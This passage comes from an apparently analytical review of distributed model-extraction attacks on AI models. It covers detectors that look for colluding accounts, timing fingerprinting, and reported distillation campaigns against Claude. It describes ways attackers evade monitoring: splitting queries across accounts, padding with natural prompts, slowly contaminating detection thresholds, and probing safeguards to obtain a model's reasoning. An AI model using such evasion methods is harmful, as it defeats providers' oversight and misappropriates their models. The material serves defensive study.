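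An extraction split over many accounts is just as query-efficient, because the attacker pools the answers. Splitting requires more accounts, but an attacker who needs fewer queries also needs fewer accounts. Active selection is therefore an advantage when the provider monitors each account separately.

Khilar calculates how little evidence each account retains, using a score for how concentrated a set of queries is. The score averages 1 for independent queries from ordinary traffic and rises as the queries become more alike. If a whole campaign scores S and the attacker divides it at random among K accounts, then any *m* of those accounts taken together score about

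1 + (m/K)(S − 1).

With S = 11 and K = 50, one account scores 1.2, two accounts score 1.4, and all fifty score 11. A customer who often asks about one subject could easily score more than 1.4. Nearly all the evidence comes from scoring the whole group together, but the provider doesn't know which accounts belong to it. The provider can't test every possible group, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 accounts from 1,000.

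### Early tests for collusion

Kesarwani and colleagues (2018) proposed a monitor meant to cover groups of users as well as single ones. It trains a stand-in copy of the model on users' queries to estimate how much those users have learned. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of it on image models and found that it also gave high scores to ordinary customers, whose queries are informative too.

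Xie and colleagues concluded that detectors based on a user's history cannot stop a distributed attack, so they scored each query separately. This makes the number of accounts irrelevant, but the scores were too weak to block attackers without also blocking many customers.

FDINET, Yao and colleagues' detector, compares accounts in pairs. The provider chooses 20 or 100 typical training images for each class of the victim model. FDINET then measures each query's distance from each of the typical images of its predicted class at five layers of the victim's network, giving 100 or 500 distances per query. A small classifier uses these distances to label each query as normal or suspicious, and FDINET averages the labels over a batch of queries.

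With batches of 50, FDINET detected between 80% and 100% of attack batches on four image models, with at most 4.1% false alarms. Generated images were easiest to detect, at 97% or more, although attacks that use them usually need the most queries. Some of the other results are probably optimistic because, for three of the models, the classifier was trained on images from the same collection that two of the attacks drew on, though not on the same images.

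To look for collusion, FDINET compares the average distances of two accounts, *u* and *v*, with a standard test:

t = (x̄ᵤ − x̄ᵥ) / (s√(1/nᵤ + 1/nᵥ)).

Here x̄ᵤ and x̄ᵥ are the averages, s measures how much the distances vary, and nᵤ and nᵥ are the numbers of queries. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the accounts' queries came from the same source. FDINET treats two suspicious accounts as colluding when the p-value is above 0.05. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and report over 91% accuracy for every attack.

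This rule treats the absence of a detectable difference as evidence of collusion. With few queries, the test may find no difference between two unrelated accounts. The simulation avoided this problem by giving every account 50,000 queries, as many as Yao and colleagues used for a whole attack elsewhere in the paper. An account sending 33 queries a week would take about 29 years to send that many.

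FDINET also could not reliably distinguish Knockoff accounts from ActiveThief accounts, because both attacks drew on the same photographs. The attacks chose photographs by different rules, but the difference was too small to separate them, even over 50,000 queries. Two unrelated attackers who used the same public dataset could therefore look like one. The number of comparisons is another obstacle, since 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs.

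### Looking for accounts that deviate together

Khilar's monitor, described in a single-author preprint, searches the whole population of accounts for a suspicious group. It is meant for cases where payment details, devices and network addresses don't reveal which accounts belong together. Every week, it takes the following steps:

1. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into a point, as in Liu and colleagues' detector.
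2. The monitor summarises the topics of each account's prompts.
3. It subtracts what an ordinary account with the same number of queries would have sent, based on the previous four weeks, and allows for how much ordinary queries vary.
4. It compares the remaining deviations and selects a group of accounts that deviate in the same direction.
5. It scores the group and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores from whole past weeks.

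The topic summary is a list of sums of the form

ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x)),

where φ(x) is the position of prompt x and ω is a randomly chosen direction and scale. Each term can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on the prompt's position. For similar prompts, the arrows point the same way and add up to a long one. For unrelated prompts, they mostly cancel.

Khilar's original detector, called two-scale, gives more weight to accounts that deviate further. Suppose one customer asks only about chemistry and deviates by 9 units in that direction, while three attack accounts each deviate by 3 units towards maths. The strength of a direction is the sum of the squared deviations along it. Chemistry therefore has a strength of 9² = 81 and maths only 3 × 3² = 27, so the detector selects the chemistry customer. If the attackers replace half of their prompts with ordinary ones, their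 deviations shrink to 1.5 and the strength of maths falls to 6.75.

A variant called hollowed selection scales every account's deviation to the same length and leaves out each account's comparison with itself. The chemistry enthusiast, who deviates alone, therefore contributes nothing. The three attack accounts have a combined strength of 2, whether or not they add ordinary prompts. Real padding does weaken the detector somewhat, because ordinary prompts also blur the direction in which the attack accounts deviate.

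The other variant, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. It can find a campaign even when a group of ordinary users is the most strongly linked, but it needs a higher threshold because scoring more groups makes a high score by chance more likely.

### The most coordinated ordinary users

A search for coordinated accounts will find groups of similar accounts even in weeks without an attack. Students with the same homework deadline ask similar questions in the same week, and a company may send prompts from one template through several accounts. The threshold has to be high enough that these groups are not flagged.

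Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive group of ordinary users stays below in the other 99%. A campaign triggers an alarm only if it scores higher. If the barrier is 3, a campaign scoring 2.5 would not trigger one, even if no ordinary group resembled it in any other way.

In a controlled experiment with simulated customers, attackers selected CIFAR-10 images to query, either by uncertainty or with K-center, and spread 10,000 queries over 20 of 100 accounts. The monitor detected every campaign when the customers behaved independently, but none when about one tight group of ten customers with a shared interest appeared in each window. Active selection did make the attackers' queries cluster, but the campaigns scored only 26 to 30 for concentration, while the customer groups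 scored 83 to 159.

Coordination among ordinary users also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared direction among real accounts with the strongest in traffic whose queries had been shuffled between accounts. The real figure was 1.14 times the shuffled one in one period of chat logs and 2.22 times in a later period of the same logs. A detection rate from one period or one provider may therefore not hold for another.

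### Tests on real chat traffic

Khilar treated each hashed IP address in the WildChat log as an account. The simulated attacker again sent about 1,640 queries a week through 50 colluding accounts, which replaced ordinary accounts and were each about as active as a typical user. Khilar counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm when the campaign was present and raised none for comparable traffic without it.

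The monitor was designed and adjusted on 24 development weeks. The table gives the percentage of those weeks in which each of four methods detected each campaign. "All accounts" tests whether the traffic as a whole has shifted, and MMD is the measure Liu and colleagues use.

| Prompts sent by the colluding accounts | Two-scale | All accounts | MMD | Single accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (MetaMathQA) | 93% | 71% | 60% | At most 1% |
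| Programming tasks (Magicoder) | 62% | 46% | 32% | 0% |
| Broad instructions (Alpaca) | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts on a narrow topic | 12% | 4% | 27% | 0% |
| Random real users' prompts | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms | 0.7% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The difference between the maths and Alpaca campaigns partly supports the idea that efficient attacks are easier to detect. Only 1.48% of ordinary prompts in the log were about maths, so an attacker who wants a model's mathematical skill would need about 111,000 queries to collect 1,640 maths prompts by sampling ordinary traffic. Asking only about maths saves about 109,000 of those queries, but it also makes the campaign narrower than ordinary traffic, which is what the detector responds to. Alpaca could be just as efficient for an attacker who wants a model that follows general instructions, yet the detector missed it almost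 every time.

Khilar also varied the campaigns in ways that bear more directly on efficiency. Sending four rephrasings of each maths problem, which should teach a substitute model less per query, lowered detection from 88% to 80%. Detection rose from 1% to 4% when Khilar chose real prompts on a broad topic to be as different from one another as possible, rather than at random. This selection resembles K-center, but it uses the prompts' positions rather than a substitute's predictions. Khilar treats differences below about 15 percentage points between separate runs as noise, so neither change is clear evidence that the detector responds to how informative the queries are. Khilar didn't compare the copies these campaigns would have produced.

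Because the development weeks had influenced the design, Khilar then froze the whole procedure and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The next table gives the results for windows of 64 to 252 accounts.

| Traffic added to ordinary users' | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Maths campaign, half natural prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Random real users' prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
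| Legitimate maths evaluation, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Legitimate maths evaluation, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| False alarms without added traffic | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Only hollowed selection detected the padded campaign. Its detection rate was 50% to 57% in three simulated campaigns, 89% with a different sentence encoder, and 96% when the windows included every account with at least five queries.

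These figures are more trustworthy than those from the development weeks, but they come from only 17 weeks of one chat log. Of the 184 predictions that Khilar recorded before running the experiments, 74 were wrong. Khilar published all the predictions with the code, which makes it easier to judge which results were surprises.

### Where the monitor fails

The last rows of the table show the most awkward problem for a provider, which is that a company testing a model on GSM8K from ten accounts looks just like an extraction campaign. Khilar designed the two-scale score to pick out generated training data, but it flagged human-written maths questions at least as often. The monitor detects groups of accounts concentrated on an unusual topic, whatever their purpose. Broad evaluations caused fewer alarms. Runs of MMLU, a test covering many subjects, triggered an alarm in only 2% to 7% of the development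 weeks.

An alarm also identifies only part of a campaign. When the two-scale detector selected a group in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts in it were colluding, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of all colluding accounts.

These tests also favoured the provider, because colluding accounts made up at least 14% of each window. Fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and properly calibrated when the share was 2.5% or less. In larger test populations, pooled from a year of traffic, two-scale detection flagged every window at a 20% share, 42% of windows at 2%, and none at 0.5%. These figures overstate what a provider could achieve, because Khilar set the threshold using the benign windows being tested, which a provider can't do.

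The detector was choosing the wrong accounts. When Khilar told it which accounts were colluding, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the campaign itself had not become less distinctive. According to Khilar's analysis, a provider needs a signal roughly √A times as strong to find the group as it would if it already knew the group, where A is the number of accounts. For 10,000 accounts, the signal must be about 100 times as strong. Multi-outlier selection usually found the right group in the larger populations, but its false-alarm rate was at least 5% with thresholds a provider could set in practice.

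The threshold is also hard to set because the past queries a provider bases it on may already contain an attack. The provider has to use real queries from past weeks, since shuffling them between accounts removes the coordination among ordinary users that the threshold has to allow for. When a simulated campaign grew slowly over the eight weeks before the test, detection by hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%, by two-scale from 80% to 2%, and by multi-outlier selection from 89% to zero.

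A long history does little to reduce the contamination. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of past windows contain a high-scoring campaign, its scores set the threshold. With 320 past windows, four such windows are enough. This gives a slow attacker an advantage that doesn't depend on how informative each query is.

Khilar also simulated an experiment that doesn't rely on past traffic. The provider slows down a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, the provider can calculate how often a coincidence would look like a response. The experiment detected every campaign that moved its work to colluding accounts outside the group. But it also flagged a legitimate team whose jobs switch accounts automatically in 82% to 98% of runs. The full experiment takes twelve weeks.

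### Finding the rest of a campaign from its timing

Once a provider has identified some colluding accounts, finding the others is much easier. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, a single-author preprint, Khilar (2026) does this using the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. The method doesn't use the text of the queries, so it can link accounts whose prompts look ordinary.

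The method relies on the program that assigns an attacker's requests to accounts. Suppose eight processes share 40 accounts, and each process sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends another through a randomly chosen account. At most eight requests can be in progress at once, so when one account becomes busy, another has usually just become idle, a pattern that 40 independent customers don't produce.

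The occupancy ratio measures this turn-taking. It is the variance of the total number of requests in progress, divided by the sum of the variances for the separate accounts. If the accounts are independent, the ratio is 1. If each of the eight processes is busy 80% of the time, the total has a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Each process uses any given account 2% of the time, so the separate variances add up to 40 × 8 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 6.27, and the ratio is about 0.2.

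To expand a list of known colluding accounts, the method ranks every other account by how well its activity fits theirs. One measure scores accounts highly if they are active when the known ones are idle. Another counts how often a request starts on one account within a second of an answer ending on another. To choose between measures, the method hides each known account in turn and checks which measure ranks it highest.

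Khilar tested this on a live server with 742 simulated accounts, starting with 20% of each campaign. For several common ways of assigning requests, a colluding account ranked above an unrelated one 92% to 98% of the time after 20 minutes. For others, it did so 64% to 81% of the time. In an earlier run, the method did no better than chance against accounts used by software agents that paused to run other tools. Even at 95%, if 32 colluding accounts were hidden among 702 others, each would have about 35 unrelated accounts ranked above it on average, so a reviewer would still have work to do.

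The easiest accounts to link belonged to a simulated legitimate company that shared one queue of work among ten accounts, which the method ranked perfectly. Khilar concludes that timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not why. The method also works better as a second step than as a first alarm. In logs from a real AI service, a search without any known accounts failed to find the campaigns Khilar had planted.

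Timing evidence builds up with the number of requests, regardless of what they contain, so an attacker who needs fewer queries should leave less of it. Attackers who know about the topic or timing monitors can weaken them, usually by giving up speed, accounts or useful queries. Some campaigns have the same timing as honest users.

### What shared records can reveal

Combining queries from different accounts also creates a privacy risk. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) points out that many filters against extraction and other attacks pool queries from all users, so that an attacker can't get around them by opening more accounts. The filter's response to one customer may then depend on what another customer has sent.

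If a provider rejects any image that closely resembles an earlier one from any account, its rejections can reveal what other customers have submitted. Someone could check for a particular medical scan by sending a slightly altered copy. If the provider rejects it at the first attempt, another customer has probably sent the original. A model on its own can't reveal this, because its answer to one query doesn't depend on other people's queries. Keeping separate records for each account would prevent the leak, but the filter would then miss an attack divided among accounts.

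Khilar's topic monitor reveals less to a curious customer because it examines a week of traffic at a time and is meant to pass suspicious groups to human reviewers. But Khilar acknowledges the risk, and the provider still has to store and analyse everyone's queries together.

### Making extra accounts less useful

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a defence that doesn't require the provider to identify colluding accounts. Generative models use random numbers to choose between possible answers, so 50 accounts that ask the same question normally get 50 independent answers. In this defence, the provider derives the random numbers from the meaning of the question and from how many similar questions the account has asked before, so all 50 accounts get the same answer the first time they ask.

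A customer with one account notices no change, because each answer has the same probabilities as before and asking again still produces a fresh one. An attacker who collects T answers from each of K accounts, however, may end up with many duplicates. In the simplest case, where the model generates outputs without a prompt, the attacker gets only T distinct answers instead of KT. The theoretical limit on the substitute model's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T rather than 1/√(KT), so with 50 accounts it is about seven times as large as it would be with independent answers. In experiments with images, maths and programming, substitute models trained on answers linked across accounts performed worse than those trained on independent ones.

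The protection depends on how much the questions sent from different accounts overlap. Two different maths problems have different answers even if the model uses the same random numbers for both. An attacker who varies the questions to avoid learning the same thing twice should therefore lose less than one who sends similar questions from many accounts.

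## What reported campaigns against language models show

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that attackers had run extraction campaigns against their language models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Google described one attack on its Gemini models that used 100,000 queries, about as many as Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a small neural network in 2016. Anthropic reported much larger numbers. Outsiders can't inspect the query logs behind these claims, and the accusing companies compete with those they accuse.

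According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies sent its Claude models over 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average is nearly 700 queries per account, but Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 queries for each of them. The post also argues that such campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips, which Anthropic supports, so the company has both a commercial and a political interest in the subject.

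### Hundreds of queries a day, or six

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies. It gives enough detail about four of them to estimate how many queries each account sent. Zhipu is known outside China as Z.ai.

| Alleged operator | What the accounts sent | Queries | Period | Accounts | Queries per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
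| Alibaba | Tasks with a fixed prompt asking for Claude's reasoning | 151 million | May to July | 3,500 | About 470 |
| Zhipu | Claude's earlier reasoning, to be cleaned up for training | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Saved conversations between Xiaomi's models and their users | 400,000 | 20 days | 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Its own customers' requests, relayed as they arrived | 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

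The figure for Alibaba is rough. Anthropic reports the 3,500 accounts for the campaign's peak, when they sent nearly 3 million queries a day, or about 860 each. It also reports a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which would have averaged about 330 queries a day each if all had been active throughout. The estimate for Zhipu could be too low, because Anthropic attributes over 3 million queries to the company in the same ten days.

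A typical account in the chat log that Khilar used sent about 33 queries a week. An Alibaba account sent about 100 times as many, while a Moonshot account sent about 39 a week. A limit on queries per account could therefore catch the Alibaba campaign but not the Moonshot one. Even for the Alibaba campaign, the limit would be awkward to set because programmers who use AI agents can also send hundreds of requests a day. An agent may make a separate request for every step of a task.

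The query rates also determine how soon a detector has enough queries to look for a pattern. PRADA needs more than 100 distances from an account, which would take about five hours for an Alibaba account at 470 queries a day and 18 days for a Moonshot account at six. Filling one of Liu and colleagues' windows of 1,500 prompts would take an Alibaba account about three days and a Moonshot account about nine months. If the provider knew which accounts belonged together, Moonshot's accounts would together fill 20 windows a day. But those windows would contain ordinary people's requests, like the random real prompts that Khilar's monitors never flagged in the final test.

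The figure of six queries a day applies to only part of the activity Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. The total from May to July was over 23 million queries, or about 250,000 a day, of which the relay carried about 30,000. The rest may have been much more conspicuous.

### Cover that other people pay for

Some real operators seem to have avoided using their own query budget for cover. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but proxy services resell it there through accounts opened under false identities. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests. Those customers pay for answers to their own questions, so the cover costs the attacker nothing. Their requests are also real, unlike the rewritten maths problems that Khilar struggled to pass off as natural.

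When campaigns share a network of accounts, banning the accounts used in one can disrupt the others. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

In a relay, the same query serves both the customer and the extraction. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. DeepSeek reportedly picked the requests by checking whether they came from certain coding tools. This is a crude way to select useful queries from natural data, and it requires no artificial queries.

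Other companies allegedly collected answers to queries they hadn't written. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. It also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges of the service's users. In these cases, people write queries for their own purposes and someone else saves the answers, so a detector that reads only the text of the queries has nothing unusual to find.

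An attacker who uses other people's questions can't choose them freely. This matters less to a company that wants a good general assistant or coding model, since its future customers will ask similar questions. Such a company is in the same position as someone who copies a house-number classifier by querying it with real house numbers.

### Asking for more in each answer

An attacker can also save queries by getting more information from each answer, as Tramèr and colleagues did with confidence scores. For language models, the most valuable extra information is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed prompt to its requests to make Claude write out this reasoning, and used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. A student model should learn more from a worked solution than from the final answer alone, but asking for it in the same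 words millions of times creates an obvious pattern.

One company, which Anthropic doesn't name, first sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to obtain Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. This is a kind of active selection, because earlier answers determined later queries, but the company was choosing how to ask rather than which questions would be most informative. Thousands of failed attempts to get past a safeguard are also much easier to notice than thousands of photographs near a classifier's decision boundary.

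Alibaba and the others did target particular skills, mainly coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Such targeting is easier to detect when ordinary customers rarely ask about the subject. Maths was rare in Khilar's log, so a campaign that asked only about maths provided 4.2 nats of evidence per query. If 40% of a provider's ordinary traffic were about coding, a campaign of ordinary coding requests would provide only ln(1/0.4) = 0.9 nats per query, though that is still plenty of evidence over millions of queries.

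None of this suggests that the operators tried hard to limit their queries. Alibaba averaged about 1,140 queries a minute, so it sent as many in 17 minutes as Khilar's simulated attackers sent in twelve weeks. Zhipu used most of its 3 million queries to clean up data it had already extracted. Anthropic also says that, in its own research, distillation greatly improved models' targeted skills with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

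Price may explain part of this. According to a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the accused companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. With a flat monthly fee, an extra query costs nothing until the account reaches its usage limit, so the cheapest approach is to use each subscription fully rather than select queries carefully.

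The query counts also aren't enough to measure how query-efficient the campaigns were, since that depends on how good the resulting models are. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on the February accusations, treats how much distillation improves the models as the core question.

### What gave the operators away

Anthropic names several signals from the February campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Request metadata, the technical information attached to each query, led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic attributed the MiniMax campaign using metadata and infrastructure, and checked its timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected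 nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The text of the queries mattered too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. One such prompt on its own looks harmless, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Khilar's monitor checks for this kind of repetition.

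Anthropic doesn't say which signal first led it to detect each campaign. Much of its evidence helps identify who was behind the accounts, which is different from detecting that an extraction is under way. Shared payment cards and revealing metadata would expose an operator even if its queries were no more informative than a customer's. But a more efficient campaign, with fewer accounts, would leave fewer cards and addresses to connect.

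The joint advisory, published on September 8, relies on similar signs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists its indicators:

- use around the clock, without the idle periods of a human user
- unusual ratios of subscription use to use through the programming interface
- new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum use
- coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts
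- sudden changes in identifying metadata

All of these signals concern how people use the accounts, not what they ask. An account that sends six queries a day would trigger few of them unless the provider had already connected it to others. A business that runs automated jobs overnight could trigger several.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected extractors, for example by varying the style or limiting the depth of reasoning. A customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why. According to the advisory, the campaigns' operators already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, much as Canetti and Karchmer's covert learner does.

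The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report. It followed a White House memo in April that made the same general accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory is only limited confirmation of Anthropic's report, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have used some of the same evidence. Some details are also inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

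### Blocking the request for reasoning

Detection didn't always stop a campaign. After Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic has since focused on protecting Claude's reasoning. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%.

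The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic's main measures are to restrict the movement of reasoning data between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and ban persistent abusers, cap their usage or charge them for blocked queries. The charge gives attackers a new reason to limit their queries, since 12,000 failed tests would no longer be free.

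Splitting the requests among many accounts should help the attacker less against this classifier, because it doesn't need a long history from each account. The classifier would presumably do little against someone who collects only ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

Anthropic says its distillation safeguards have a false-positive rate below 0.1% and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. If the rate applies to single requests, the system could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Z.ai, which Anthropic again accused of distilling Claude, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

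The reported reduction is harder to interpret than the false-positive rate. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so attackers who switched to methods it misses would look the same in its figures as attackers who gave up.

### The campaigns nobody reports

Public accounts of extraction cover only campaigns that a provider noticed and chose to describe. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, and its distillation cases include only campaigns that it could attribute with high confidence to a particular company.

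Suppose attackers run 10 loud campaigns and 100 quiet ones, and providers detect 90% of the loud ones and 5% of the quiet ones. The providers would then report nine loud campaigns and five quiet ones. Although 91% of the campaigns were quiet, readers would conclude that most attackers rely on volume, because 95 of the quiet campaigns escaped detection.
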